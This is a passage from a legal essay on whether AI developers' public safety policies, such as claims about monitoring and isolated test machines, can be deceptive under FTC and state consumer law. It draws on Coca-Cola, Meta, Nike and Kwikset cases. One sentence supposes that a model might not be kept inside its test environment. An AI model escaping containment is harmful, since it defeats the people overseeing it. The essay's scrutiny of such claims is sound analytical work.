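The text is also partly addressed to customers. The signatories write that every company should develop its technology in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public", and that the four layers will give both groups confidence. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote in a post the next day that the accord "should give people more confidence" that the technology will work as intended. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the post. A company that later argued the accord was only a gesture toward the government would have to explain these passages.

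For now the accord is mostly a promise about the future, so a deception case brought this month would need evidence that a signatory never meant to comply. That would change if a company's sales page said it "follows the White House accord" when it had no outside auditor, which would closely resemble a false claim of Safe Harbor compliance. It is easy to check whether a company has an auditor or a board committee, but not how good they are. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor and still describe its arrangements truthfully, as long as the auditor was independent.

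It is uncertain whether the current FTC would bring such a case. In December 2025 it set aside an order against Rytr, an AI writing service, partly because the order burdened innovation. Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a narrower policy, under which the agency still pursues false statements about what AI products can do. A false claim about an audit is not quite a statement of that kind, but in a sales pitch it is ordinary false advertising. Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* notes that the administration's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review older investigations for theories that unduly burden innovation. The plan does not tell state attorneys general to do the same.

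### When a non-binding policy is only a plan

The companies have a good reply based on the same doctrine used against them. If the net impression comes from the whole document, then "voluntary", "non-binding" and "subject to change" are part of it. A reader who sees those words learns that the company wants to keep its options open. She forms the kind of expectation she would form if a friend said that he planned to come to dinner but couldn't promise, and the friend would not have lied to her if he then stayed at home.

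On this view, legal force and factual message are less separate than the three footnotes suggest. A company that would owe damages for skipping a test is less likely to skip it, so a company that declines to accept that risk gives the reader some evidence about its future conduct as well as about her rights. The disclaimer should make her a little less confident that the company will run the next test, and it probably does have that effect on a reasonable reader.

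A policy statement that the FTC proposed in July 2026 gives this reply some support. It concerns AI companies that secretly steer their systems away from accurate answers. According to Mondaq's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the FTC treats accuracy as what consumers expect "absent contrary disclosure", and accepts that a company may change what they can reasonably expect. If a disclosure can change what people expect of a chatbot's answers, it can presumably also change what they expect of a safety plan.

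Most of these companies began publishing safety plans before any law required them to. A company that publishes its plans, clearly marks them as plans and changes course for good reasons has told the public more than a competitor that publishes nothing. Treating that as deception would also be unfair, because the company would have been wiser to stay silent.

These arguments are persuasive for statements about the future but have almost no bearing on statements about the present or the past. A reader who knows that a plan may change has not been misled when it changes. But "staff watch at all hours" describes a current practice, and a reader who is told that the document is non-binding will still believe that the monitoring is happening.

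Even for a plan, the reply works only if the company really has the plan. Suppose the company writes, "We intend to test our next model on isolated machines. This is not a binding commitment, and we may revise it." A reader should conclude only that the company has this intention now. If it has already booked machines with internet access for that test, the statement has misled her about its intention. But she has no complaint if the company had the intention in January, honestly changed its mind in March and corrected the page the same week.

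The difficult case is when a company changes its plan in March but doesn't correct the page until September. The words "we may revise it" don't help the company much, because readers will take an unrevised page to mean an unrevised plan. A warning that the plan may change *without notice* would help more, since readers could not then safely treat the page as current. But few companies would want to admit to customers that their safety page may be out of date. Anthropic and OpenAI have instead promised to publish their changes, and after *Gateway Learning*, a promise of notice is itself a statement that can turn out to be false.

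A survey could test how well the reply describes real readers. Researchers would show subscribers a safety promise with or without a non-binding label, then ask whether the company tested its latest model and whether it will test the next one. If the companies are right, the label should noticeably lower the share who are sure about the next model but hardly affect what people believe about the latest one. If it lowered neither, that would suggest readers ignore the label, and the reply would fail even for statements about plans.

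Of the real documents, Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap comes closest to meeting these conditions, because Anthropic calls its targets public goals and promises to grade itself on them. If Anthropic tried to reach one of them and failed, the reply would probably succeed. OpenAI would have more trouble using the reply for its promise to halt development of a Critical model, because the Preparedness Framework has no similar label and invites the public to trust that OpenAI will adhere to it. OpenAI could not use the reply at all for its statement that its environments "are continuously monitored".

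## Promises, goals and sales talk

If the invented company had published only the sentence "Safety is our priority", it would hardly have needed a disclaimer, because it could have argued that the sentence was puffery. Courts separate puffery from claims that can deceive by looking at how specific a statement is and whether anyone could test it. For opinions, they also consider how much more the speaker knows than the listener, and for promises, whether the speaker meant them at the time.

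### Puffery

Judge Deahl (2024), in *Earth Island Institute v. The Coca-Cola Company*, describes two kinds of puffery. One is a claim of superiority so vague that it amounts to an opinion, such as the Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." The other is a plainly false boast that nobody takes literally, such as "Red Bull gives you wings". He quotes a leading torts treatise's description of the doctrine as "a seller's privilege to lie his head off", as long as the seller stays vague.

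The same words can be puffery on one reading and a real claim on another. In *Pearson v. Chung*, a customer whose dry cleaner had allegedly lost his pants sought $67 million because the cleaner's sign promised "Satisfaction Guaranteed". The cleaner had already paid him $150, the value of the pants. He lost at trial and again in 2008 at the D.C. Court of Appeals, Washington's highest local court. No sensible person would read the sign as a promise to meet any demand, but Deahl thinks a customer who read it as a promise to pay for lost clothes would have had a plausible claim. Likewise, a company that calls its models "rigorously tested" has not committed itself to any particular number of tests, but a reader can fairly conclude that it ran some.

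The text around a slogan can also make it more specific. The Fifth Circuit held in 2000 that "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery by itself. But the court found it misleading when Papa John's used it alongside comparisons of its dough and sauce with Pizza Hut's, because the comparisons implied that its methods made a discernible difference to the pizza, and there was no quantifiable difference. The invented company could probably call itself "a leader in AI safety" without risk. If it added that its rivals test on ordinary machines while it uses isolated ones, readers would take the two sentences together to mean that its models are measurably safer.

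Judges disagree about words with a range of meanings. In *Bimbo Bakeries v. Sycamore* (2022), a jury found that a bakery had falsely advertised bread and other goods in Utah as "local" when it made them all in other states, some as far away as Alaska. The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Utah, threw out the verdict because it thought nobody could verify whether something was "local". It also thought that whether consumers agree with a statement makes no difference if the statement is not one of fact.

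Deahl rejected this reasoning. Someone in Washington who says he supports the "local" football team probably means the Commanders and might mean the Baltimore Ravens, but he has deceived you if he supports the Los Angeles Rams. The two decisions are compatible because *Bimbo* was about the federal Lanham Act and Deahl was interpreting the District's own consumer statute. Deahl's approach seems better for safety claims, because even if people disagree about how strong a filter must be to count as a "robust safeguard", a filter that the company has switched off is not one.

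Deahl cites state and federal decisions holding that the jury should usually decide whether a statement is puffery, and that a judge should decide only when the answer is clear. This matters because a company that cannot get a case dismissed has to hand over internal documents, which may show that its employees did not believe what it told the public.

### Opinions and superior knowledge

When a developer says it judges its new model's risk to be low, subscribers cannot check that opinion the way a diner's customers can check "World's Best Cup of Coffee" by tasting it. They give the opinion weight mostly because the developer has run tests that they cannot repeat. They will therefore assume that the company really holds the opinion and knows of nothing that seriously undermines it. If the company's own testers had reported the opposite, the statement would mislead subscribers even though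 the word "judge" marks it as an opinion.

A developer could show the limits of its opinion by disclosing the basis for it, for example that two of its five testers disagreed. Readers can then discount the opinion accordingly, and the FTC generally does not challenge such opinions.

### Coca-Cola's recycling goals

A person who makes a promise about next year implies that he intends to keep it. The promise itself is neither true nor false today, but courts treat the intention as a fact. Deahl quotes an English judge who said in 1885 that a man's state of mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion".

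Intent matters in Section 5 cases about promises, although Section 5 does not otherwise require it. When a company makes a promise, often the only thing that could be false at the time is its intention to keep it, so the government has to find out what the company was planning.

Earth Island Institute, a public interest group, sued Coca-Cola in the District of Columbia over its environmental claims. The group alleged that Coca-Cola generates 2.9 million metric tons of plastic waste a year, more than any other company in the world. Coca-Cola had said on its website that it would make all its packaging recyclable by 2025 and use at least 50% recycled material in its packaging by 2030. On Twitter it announced a plan to help collect and recycle a bottle or can for every one it sold by 2030. The company also made vaguer statements, such as "We act in ways to create a more sustainable and better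 shared future."

The trial judge dismissed the case because he thought the statements were aspirations without measurable promises, they were about the company rather than its goods, and Earth Island could not combine separate statements into one misrepresentation. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Coca-Cola Must Once Again Face Sustainable Lawsuit*, a law firm's commentary, quotes his view that courts cannot be expected to decide whether a company is "actually committed to creating a 'world without waste'". That reasoning would protect most corporate value statements and codes of conduct, since courts would not examine whether a company puts people first or expects integrity of all its staff, as it claims.

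In August 2024 the D.C. Court of Appeals reversed. Deahl wrote that a reasonable consumer could take the recycling targets to mean that Coca-Cola was taking the steps needed to reach them. Earth Island alleged that it had taken no serious steps. Deahl wrote that a consumer could also conclude that recycling would greatly reduce the harm from the company's plastic. According to the complaint, only 8.7% of recyclable plastic in the United States is recycled. Deahl compared the company's wider message about sustainability to advertising low-tar cigarettes as healthier.

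He illustrated the point about promises with a husband who assures his wife that he will do what it takes to lose a lot of weight this year. The husband has no intention of changing his diet or exercising, and six months later he tells her that he is doing what it takes. He has misled her both times, the second time more blatantly. If he had dieted seriously but lost no weight, she could not complain that he had misled her. A token effort, such as eating one salad, would not make his assurances honest.

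Coca-Cola's other arguments failed too. The statute defines goods and services broadly enough to include how a company makes its packaging and what happens to that packaging afterwards. Earth Island could rely on several statements together if consumers might plausibly see them together, and Deahl thought that anyone curious about the company's environmental record would find them with some casual Googling. He cautioned that a plaintiff cannot take sentences out of context or assemble a collection that no consumer would come across. Earth Island had also limited its case to statements that Coca-Cola was still making, including those still on its website. On that view, the invented company is still making its promise as long as the old policy stays online.

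The court had to assume that Earth Island's allegations were true, so its ruling doesn't prove them. Deahl also acknowledged that reasonable consumers might dismiss talk of sustainability as "vacuous corporate jargon". He was interpreting a broad local statute, and courts elsewhere can follow the Tenth Circuit instead. Still, his approach gives investigators specific evidence to look for. If the invented company also promised to halt development of any model that crosses a danger line, an investigator could ask whether it has given anyone the authority to order a halt and whether it has planned how a halt would happen. If it has done neither and its budget assumes that development will never stop, the promise looks like the husband's. If the company made real preparations and then abandoned them when a rival moved ahead, the promise was probably honest when it was made.

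### The states' federal case against Meta

The closest parallels to a trial of AI safety claims are lawsuits over children's use of social media. In October 2023, 33 states jointly sued Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Florida filed its own suit. The states alleged that Meta had designed its apps to keep young people using them compulsively and had misled the public about the harm.

In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Largely Denying in Part Meta's Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers lists some of the safety statements in the complaint:

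- Instagram's website described the app as a "safe and supportive community".
- Meta prepared a statement in 2021, in response to a television exposé, that "Protecting our community is more important than maximizing our profits."
- Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in 2018 that the company was focused on making Facebook good for people's wellbeing.
- Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told CBS in 2019 that teen well-being was a top priority.

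Nearly all of this is the kind of language that companies defend as puffery, and an AI developer could put any of these sentences on its own website with a word or two changed. Gonzalez Rogers nevertheless let most of the deception claims proceed. She wrote that Meta's "alleged yearslong public campaign of deception" fit readily within the state statutes, and she was unwilling to "parse and isolate every alleged misrepresentation", as Meta had asked. That refusal hurt Meta because the puffery defense works best one sentence at a time. (She cut back the claims about the design of the apps much further, under Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.)

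Twenty-nine states remained in the joint suit by the summer of 2026, and Meta asked the judge to rule for it without a trial. It gave seven grounds, including that some of the statements were opinions protected by the First Amendment and that others were puffery or aspiration. The states offered evidence of more than a hundred statements, but the briefs mostly discussed denials that the apps were addictive. In a 2018 statement to the BBC, Meta denied that wanting its apps to be addictive ever influenced their design. In 2021, Mosseri told Congress that he did not believe the research suggested Meta's products were addictive, and Antigone Davis, Meta's head of safety, told Congress, "I disagree with calling our products addictive."

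In the *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that a jury should decide whether Meta's denials that its apps are addictive were false. Meta argued that they could not be false because the standard diagnostic manuals do not list social media addiction as a disorder. She answered that Meta had denied addictiveness in general terms, without mentioning a diagnosis, and that people could reasonably take this to mean that Meta did not design its apps to make teenagers use them compulsively to their detriment.

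Meta's internal documents made the denials harder to defend. One 2019 presentation contained the words "addiction is common on IG" (Instagram), and Zuckerberg agreed in a deposition that Meta knew problematic use was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users. Mosseri and Davis phrased their remarks as opinions, but the public could not see this research when it heard them. An AI executive is in a similar position if he says he does not believe his company's model is dangerous when his staff have told him that it is.

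Meta's puffery defense therefore did not keep the case from a jury, but the judge did not decide which of Meta's slogans, if any, were actionable. One triable statement was enough to defeat Meta's motion against the deception claims as a whole. Neither side had given her a definite list of the statements at issue, so she declined to make findings about specific ones and ordered the states to identify them before trial.

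### The New Mexico verdict

New Mexico sued Meta separately in state court in Santa Fe, and its case reached a verdict first. The attorney general's office alleged that Meta had presented its platforms as safe for children despite repeated warnings from its own employees and outside experts. Judge Bryan Biedscheid refused to dismiss the suit in May 2024 (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Fails to Escape New Mexico AG's Child Sex Abuse Lawsuit*, 2024) and denied all of Meta's motions for summary judgment in January 2026 (New Mexico Political Report, *New Mexico AG's lawsuit against Meta heads to trial*, 2026).

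Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn't Guaranteed in New Mexico AG's Trial* (2026) quotes the state's lawyer, Donald Migliori, telling jurors that Meta "clearly knew that youth safety is not its corporate priority". So the state treated a statement about priorities as something it could disprove. PBS's *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children* reports that Meta's lawyers responded that the company discloses risks and tries to remove harmful content. On March 24, 2026, the jury found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and had engaged in "unconscionable" practices that took unfair advantage of children.

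In the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), Biedscheid explains that he instructed jurors to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who used the platforms because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would not have used them if it had. The jury found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. The number of violations therefore did not depend on how many misleading sentences Meta had published. If 2,400 New Mexico subscribers would have turned down the invented company's chatbot had they known about its unwatched tests, the same method would allow a penalty of up to $12 million.

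Officials usually quote a larger total of $942 million, which includes money from a second trial. After that trial, held without a jury, Biedscheid ruled in August that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance. The New Mexico Department of Justice's briefing *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) puts the money for youth mental health at $567 million. The other $375 million came from the consumer-protection claims and covers unconscionable practices as well as misleading statements. The published totals do not show which statements persuaded the jury, so the verdict is good evidence that jurors will punish a company for misrepresenting safety, but weak evidence that they would do so over a slogan alone.

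(A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable the day after the New Mexico verdict, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), but for negligent design, which does not require a misleading statement. The same article describes New Mexico's case as the template for the eight states that sued OpenAI in October.)

### The 2026 settlement

The federal trial began on August 18, 2026, and the states announced a settlement eight days later. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) puts it at up to $17 billion over ten years, subject to court approval. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) lists 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories as parties, but not New Mexico.

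Meta's settlement with the states is worth up to $17 billion, but 30% of that depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar safety features and together paying the same amount, Meta said, according to The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). If they don't, the states would get about $12 billion. California expects between $1.5 billion and $2.1 billion, depending on the final total.

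Meta also agreed to default time limits for users under 18, an independent auditor, and an injunction against further false, misleading or deceptive statements about its safety features. The injunction would probably be the most useful term for a regulator to copy in a case against an AI developer, because it would let a court punish any later misleading safety claim as a violation of its order. But the settlement also covers claims about app design and the collection of children's data, so nobody can tell how much of the money was for Meta's statements about safety. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that Meta denied the allegations. Because the case ended before a verdict, no federal jury decided whether phrases like "safe and supportive community" were more than sales talk.

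### Placing the five kinds of safety-policy statement

These decisions suggest a rough order for the statements in AI safety policies, from easiest to hardest to sue over. The examples come from the invented company.

| Statement | Kind | What would make it deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| "We tested this model before release." | Past fact | The company ran no test, or one too slight to deserve the name |
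| "Staff watch our tests at all hours." | Present practice | Nobody is watching while the page is online |
| "We will halt development if a model crosses this line." | Conditional promise | The company did not intend to halt, or had no means of doing so, when it made or repeated the promise |
| "We judge this model's risk to be low." | Opinion about risk | The company does not believe it, or is holding back results that undermine it |
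| "We aim to log all critical work by next year." | Goal | The company has taken no serious step toward it |
| "Safety is our priority." | Goal or opinion at its vaguest | Probably nothing, unless it is part of a larger misleading message |

"We tested this model before release" comes first because it is specific, test records can prove it wrong, and only the company has those records. Its only vague word is "tested", and under Deahl's approach a jury could decide whether an afternoon of casual questions falls outside any reasonable meaning of that word. In a court that follows *Bimbo*, the company would argue that nobody can verify the word.

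A description of present practice is nearly as strong a basis for a deception claim. It is slightly weaker because companies tend to soften such sentences with words like "by default", as OpenAI does in its sentence about sandboxing, and a plaintiff then has to prove that the exception had become the usual practice. In one respect it is more dangerous for the company, because it can become false when the practice changes, even if nobody edits the sentence.

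A conditional promise is specific, but until a model crosses the line, the company has had no chance to break it, so a plaintiff must show from budgets, emails or missing procedures that the company never meant to keep it. Once the condition is met, the promise moves up the scale. If the invented company is still developing a model that has crossed the line, readers of the unchanged page will believe that development has stopped. OpenAI's promise about Critical models reached that point when the company classified Astra as Critical.

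Opinions about risk are hard to classify because so much depends on the basis for them. A general remark that AI can be developed safely is close to puffery, while a judgment about a named model, published by the only people who have seen its test results, is closer to Mosseri's remark about the research on addiction. Because experts can honestly disagree about risk, a plaintiff would still need internal documents showing that the company's own staff had concluded otherwise.

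Goals rank lower because everyone knows people miss them, and Deahl agreed that missing one is not deception. A goal with a number and a date, like Coca-Cola's, is stronger than one without, because readers assume that work has begun. A label such as Anthropic's "not hard commitments" helps a company that tried and failed, but not one that assigned nobody to the work.

The last claim, "Safety is our priority", names no action, and almost any company can point to something it did for safety. But "priority" implies a ranking, and Meta's sentence about community and profits made the ranking explicit. The states alleged that Zuckerberg vetoed a permanent ban on filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, although a colleague had noted that outside experts were "nearly unanimous on the harm here". One such decision would not disprove a general statement about priorities, but a long series of them might,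 especially if the company had also made specific safety claims that turned out to be false.

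## Whether safety policies reach consumers and matter to them

The invented company's sentence "Staff watch our tests at all hours" is specific, easy to check and false. But the company can reply that it wrote the sentence for regulators and researchers, and that no subscriber read it or would have cared. If so, it has misinformed some policy experts without deceiving consumers.

### In or affecting commerce

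Section 5 covers only practices "in or affecting commerce", which means roughly trade among the states or with foreign countries. A company that sells chatbot subscriptions nationwide is plainly engaged in commerce, so its better argument would be that publishing a paper about dangerous-capability tests is not commerce.

The word "affecting" makes that argument hard to win, because a statement can help sell a product without mentioning a price. In *Kasky v. Nike, Inc* (2002), a case about a shoe company's public statements, the California Supreme Court relied on a 1977 Seventh Circuit decision about an egg trade association. The association had denied that there was scientific evidence that eating eggs increased the risk of heart disease, in response to publicity that, according to the FTC, had steadily reduced egg consumption. The Seventh Circuit held that the FTC could regulate the association's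 statements to the extent that they were false or misleading, however important the public debate. That ruling was about the First Amendment, not the commerce requirement. Still, an association that defends eggs in general is further from a sale than an AI company that describes how it tests its own product.

The argument would be much stronger for a research institute that published the same policy and sold nothing.

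### Business customers, reporters and unread documents

Business customers are the buyers most likely to read a safety policy. A bank may ask for the policy before it buys chatbot accounts for its staff. The FTC treats businesses as consumers, as it did in its case about Corpay's fuel cards. In a case about claims made to a bank, the government could point to a customer who probably relied on the policy, but it would have to judge the claims as the bank's security team would understand them.

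Individual subscribers are more likely to learn about a policy from the news. Under *Kasky*, the audience for commercial speech includes reporters and reviewers who are likely to repeat a company's message to buyers. But a company probably isn't responsible for a reporter's mistakes. If the invented company writes that it tests its "most capable" models on isolated machines and a newspaper drops the qualification, the newspaper has made the broader claim. If the company then quotes the article's broader claim on its sales page, the company has made that claim too.

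The FTC doesn't have to produce a customer who read a company's policy, and in *Gateway Learning* it did not allege that any customer had. But a statement has to be likely to mislead consumers. A safety policy probably fails that test if almost no subscriber opens it and neither the press nor the sales team ever mentions it, because consumers are then unlikely to encounter it even indirectly.

The defense that subscribers never read the safety policy also hurts the company, because those subscribers never see the policy's exceptions. The FTC once excused a possibly misleading contest headline because nobody could enter without reading the text that corrected it, but people can open a chatbot account without reading the safety policy. If subscribers see one of the policy's promises on a sales page, the company can hardly argue both that they never read the policy and that they understood its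 limits.

### The presumption of materiality

The FTC presumes that express claims are material, based on reasoning from a 1980 Supreme Court decision about an electric utility's advertising. A business that pays to promote its products presumably believes that consumers are interested in what it tells them. This inference works well for a sentence on a sign-up page but less well for one in an appendix that the company published for researchers. The Court also limited the inference to cases where nothing has distorted the decision to advertise, and a law that requires a company to publish its safety framework arguably distorts that decision. A developer could therefore argue that claims in its compliance framework should not be presumed material, though the argument would be much weaker if the marketing department had copied sentences from the framework.

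The FTC presumes that health and safety claims matter to consumers, but that presumption may not cover frontier safety policies. When the FTC accused Firestone of misrepresenting the safety of its tires, it called safety "an issue of great significance to consumers". Drivers care about tire safety because they are in the car. Frontier safety policies are mostly about catastrophes, such as chemical attacks, that would mainly harm people who have never used the chatbot. Choosing a careful developer does not make a subscriber noticeably safer from such an attack than her neighbors, so the company can argue that its policy is not about safety in the FTC's sense.

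The government has a fairly good answer. The presumption also covers "other areas with which the reasonable consumer would be concerned", and the FTC does not ask whether consumers' preferences are objectively justified. If a subscriber would rather not pay a company that runs dangerous tests with nobody watching, that preference counts. Some of the policy also affects her directly, because a company that cannot keep a model inside its test environment may not be able to control an agent that reads her email.

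A claim can also be material without affecting a purchase. The FTC accused Volkswagen of giving owners inaccurate instructions for installing oil filters, which mattered only after they had bought the car. Similarly, a safety claim might lead an existing subscriber to connect her email account, upload medical records or let her child use the chatbot.

### Evidence that buyers care

The FTC will always consider evidence against the presumption. The invented company might offer a survey showing that 3% of its subscribers had heard of its safety policy. That would show that few of them knew the document, but it would be weak evidence of whether they cared how the company ran its tests. A more useful survey would ask whether unwatched tests would have changed their decision to subscribe. Even that may not be enough, since Kraft lost despite a survey of that kind.

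Cancellations could also be evidence. If few subscribers left after the press reported the unwatched tests, the company could argue that nobody minded, though people also stay out of habit or because their files are on the service. If many left, the government would have to separate those who objected to the false statement from those who were frightened by the tests themselves.

If an implied claim gets no presumption of materiality, the FTC may need evidence that buyers care about it. A price difference between chatbots is unlikely to show this, because rival products differ in ability as well as in safety record. Surveys that simply ask whether safety is important will produce high numbers, since few people say it isn't.

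An experiment on the sign-up page would be better. Suppose the invented company shows 500 visitors a page with the sentence about isolated machines and another 500 the same page without it. If 60 people (12%) subscribe in the first group and 40 (8%) in the second, the sentence seems to have persuaded about four in every hundred visitors to subscribe. The margin of error on that difference is nearly 4 points, so the result is barely distinguishable from chance, and a careful lawyer would want a larger sample.

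AI companies probably hold the most useful evidence of how many people choose an AI product for its safety reputation. A company that has tested safety claims on its website has the results on file, along with notes of sales calls and the questionnaires that business customers send before they buy. The FTC could use a civil investigative demand to require the company to produce all of these. A company that kept a safety sentence on its sales page because it increased subscriptions would find it very hard to argue that the sentence was immaterial.

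The FTC is slower to sue over cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge, because sellers of such products depend on repeat customers. A monthly chatbot subscription is cheap and renews often, but a subscriber can use the chatbot for years without learning anything about how the company tests it.

### Nike's defense of its factories

The Constitution can protect a false statement even if it reaches buyers and matters to them. Governments may ban misleading commercial speech outright, but a law that restricts other speech because of its content must be the least restrictive way of serving a compelling interest. *Kasky v. Nike* is the main case on how that distinction applies when a company defends its own conduct.

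From 1996, press reports and activists accused Nike of relying on Asian factories where workers earned less than the legal minimum wage, suffered physical and sexual abuse and handled toxic chemicals without proper protection. Nike denied this in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletic directors. It said workers earned on average twice the local minimum wage and received free meals and health care. It also bought full-page newspaper advertisements about a report it had commissioned from Andrew Young, a former U.S. ambassador, who found no evidence of illegal or unsafe conditions.

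Marc Kasky, a California resident, sued Nike on behalf of the public under the state's Unfair Competition Law and false advertising law. The trial court dismissed the case on First Amendment grounds. According to *Nike, Inc., et al. v. Marc Kasky*, a case history by the free-speech group FIRE, the state appeals court agreed because it thought a campaign about corporate image called for a different analysis from product advertising. The California Supreme Court reversed by four votes to three. It had to assume that Nike's statements were false and did not decide whether they were.

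Justice Joyce Kennard's majority opinion sets out a test based on the speaker, the intended audience and the content of the message. Speech is typically commercial if someone engaged in trade promotes sales by making factual statements about its own products or operations to actual or potential buyers, or to people who influence those buyers. Universities were major buyers of athletic shoes, so Nike's letter to them met the audience requirement directly. For the press statements, Kasky relied on a letter to a newspaper in which Nike's director of communications asked shoppers to remember, during the shopping season, that Nike led its industry in improving factory conditions.

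The labor claims counted as statements about the product even though they were not about how well the shoes worked. Kennard interpreted references to a product broadly, to include how a company makes it. The court also withdrew its earlier remark that a shop's sign about cherries picked by union workers would be noncommercial speech.

### The three elements in a safety policy

An AI developer that sells subscriptions is a commercial speaker. Most of its factual statements about testing should also meet the content requirement, since testing is part of how it makes the product, as factory work is part of how Nike makes shoes. Kennard excluded opinions on general policy, such as the merits of globalization. On that reasoning, a developer's views on whether governments should slow AI development are fully protected, but its account of who watches its tests is not. Anthropic's current scaling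 policy draws nearly the same distinction by separating the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry.

The audience requirement is harder to satisfy. Kennard wrote that speech aimed primarily at consumers stays commercial even if the company has a secondary purpose of influencing investors or lawmakers. Developers can argue that their policies are aimed primarily at lawmakers and researchers, and much less at customers. This argument would not contradict *Kasky*, because the court expressly left open how it would treat speech that did not fully satisfy one of the elements.

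The outcome would depend on how the developer used the document. A court would probably treat a policy sent only to officials and academics as noncommercial speech, but if the communications director cited it in a letter urging people to subscribe, the case would resemble Nike's. OpenAI has said it wants the public to be able to trust that it adheres to its Preparedness Framework. That statement falls between these two cases because the public includes both customers and other people.

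Laws that require safety frameworks give developers one more argument for full speech protection. In a 1988 case about charitable fundraising, the U.S. Supreme Court fully protected speech in which commercial and noncommercial messages were "inextricably intertwined". According to Kennard, that applies only when something forces the speaker to combine them, as state law had in the fundraising case. But a law that makes a developer describe its safeguards doesn't make it mix the description with political opinions, and the older policies were voluntary.

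### Safety as a public controversy

Justice Ming Chin, who dissented in *Kasky*, objected that the majority had handicapped one side of a worldwide debate. Nike's critics could call it a sweatshop operator with full First Amendment protection, while Nike risked a lawsuit over any factual mistake in its reply. In the debate over AI, an activist who wrongly accused a developer of running unwatched tests would likewise generally be liable only if she knew the accusation was false or recklessly ignored the truth, while a developer that mistakenly denied running such tests could face penalties even for an honest error.

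The majority answered that a company can check facts about its own operations more easily than its critics can, and that its interest in sales will keep it talking even if it has to be accurate. The court also pointed out that the law restricted false statements of fact and left Nike free to argue for any point of view.

The court returned to the subject in *Serova v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2022), this time without a dissent. The back cover of a posthumous Michael Jackson album promised nine previously unreleased vocal tracks by the singer, and a buyer came to doubt that he had sung them all. The court applied the *Kasky* test and found that Sony's statements were commercial. Tushnet (2022) explains on her law blog that public controversy over the singer's identity made no difference. The court added that speech stays commercial even when a claim is "hard to verify", according to the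 law firm Gibson Dunn's summary, *California Supreme Court Holds That Seller's Promotional Statements About Controversial Album Are Commercial Speech* (2022). That matters for developers, who may not be sure what their models can do. But Sony printed its claim on the product, so the case is little help with documents written for experts.

The majority's assumption about sales is more doubtful for safety policies than it was for shoes. Nike was under attack and had to reassure its customers. Developers began publishing safety policies voluntarily, and one that feared lawsuits could publish less. A developer whose policy helps sell its product has a reason to keep publishing it, and that policy is also more likely to be commercial and material. If the policy doesn't help sales, the threat of lawsuits might well silence the developer, but the government would also struggle to show that the policy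 mattered to buyers. So the constitutional objection is strongest in the cases the government would find hardest to win.

*Kasky* does not bind courts outside California. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to review it but dismissed the case in 2003 without deciding it. In its leading decision, from 1983, the Court considered whether the speech was in the form of an advertisement, referred to a product and had an economic motive. It said the three together strongly suggested commercial speech and none was sufficient alone, but it declined to say that all were necessary. A twenty-page technical document doesn't look like an advertisement, so a developer would probably prefer to argue in federal court about whether it is commercial speech.

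### Private plaintiffs in California

Kasky did not have to show that he had bought Nike shoes or believed Nike's press releases, because at the time anyone could sue under California's Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the public. In November 2004 California voters passed Proposition 64, which requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. The state's public prosecutors still need only show that members of the public are likely to be deceived, and they can still collect civil penalties, which private plaintiffs cannot.

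In *In re Tobacco II Cases* (2009), smokers accused cigarette companies of decades of deception about addiction and disease. The trial judge had dissolved the class of plaintiffs because he thought the new rule required every member to prove a loss caused by the companies' statements. The California Supreme Court reversed, holding that only the named plaintiffs had to show that they had relied on the deception. They didn't have to prove that the deception was the only or even the main reason they smoked, and proof that a statement was material supports an inference of reliance. Because the advertising campaign had been so long and extensive, they also didn't have to identify particular advertisements.

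Some of this would help a subscriber to the invented chatbot. She would not lose just because she had also read articles criticizing the company, since the court held that a consumer's access to contrary information does not defeat her claim. But she would normally have to show that she had seen the safety claim and believed it. A general feeling that the company was "the careful one" would be enough only if a court treated a few years of safety publications as comparable to decades of cigarette advertising. Extending her claim to a class would also be difficult, because the class in the tobacco case consisted of people exposed to the companies' marketing, and most subscribers have probably never been exposed to a safety policy.

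In *Kwikset Corp. v. Super. Ct.* (2011), the California Supreme Court considered what counts as lost money. Kwikset had labeled locksets "Made in U.S.A." although some contained screws or pins made in Taiwan and others had been partly assembled in Mexico. An appeals court threw out the buyers' case because the locks worked. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that buyers who would not have bought the locks without the label had paid more than the locks were worth to them, and that even a trifling loss was enough to count. It compared them to people who buy kosher meat or conflict-free diamonds and care how a product was made even if they could never detect the difference.

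That reasoning fits a chatbot that answers questions well but whose maker ran its tests without observers. A subscriber who paid for one month because she believed the policy has lost money, even if she enjoyed the service. Someone who used the free version would have trouble showing any loss. An activist who suspected the policy was false and subscribed to sue would fail, because a plaintiff must have relied on the statement being true. The four nonprofits that have sued five AI developers under the same law will need to show losses of their own.

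### A looser rule in the District of Columbia

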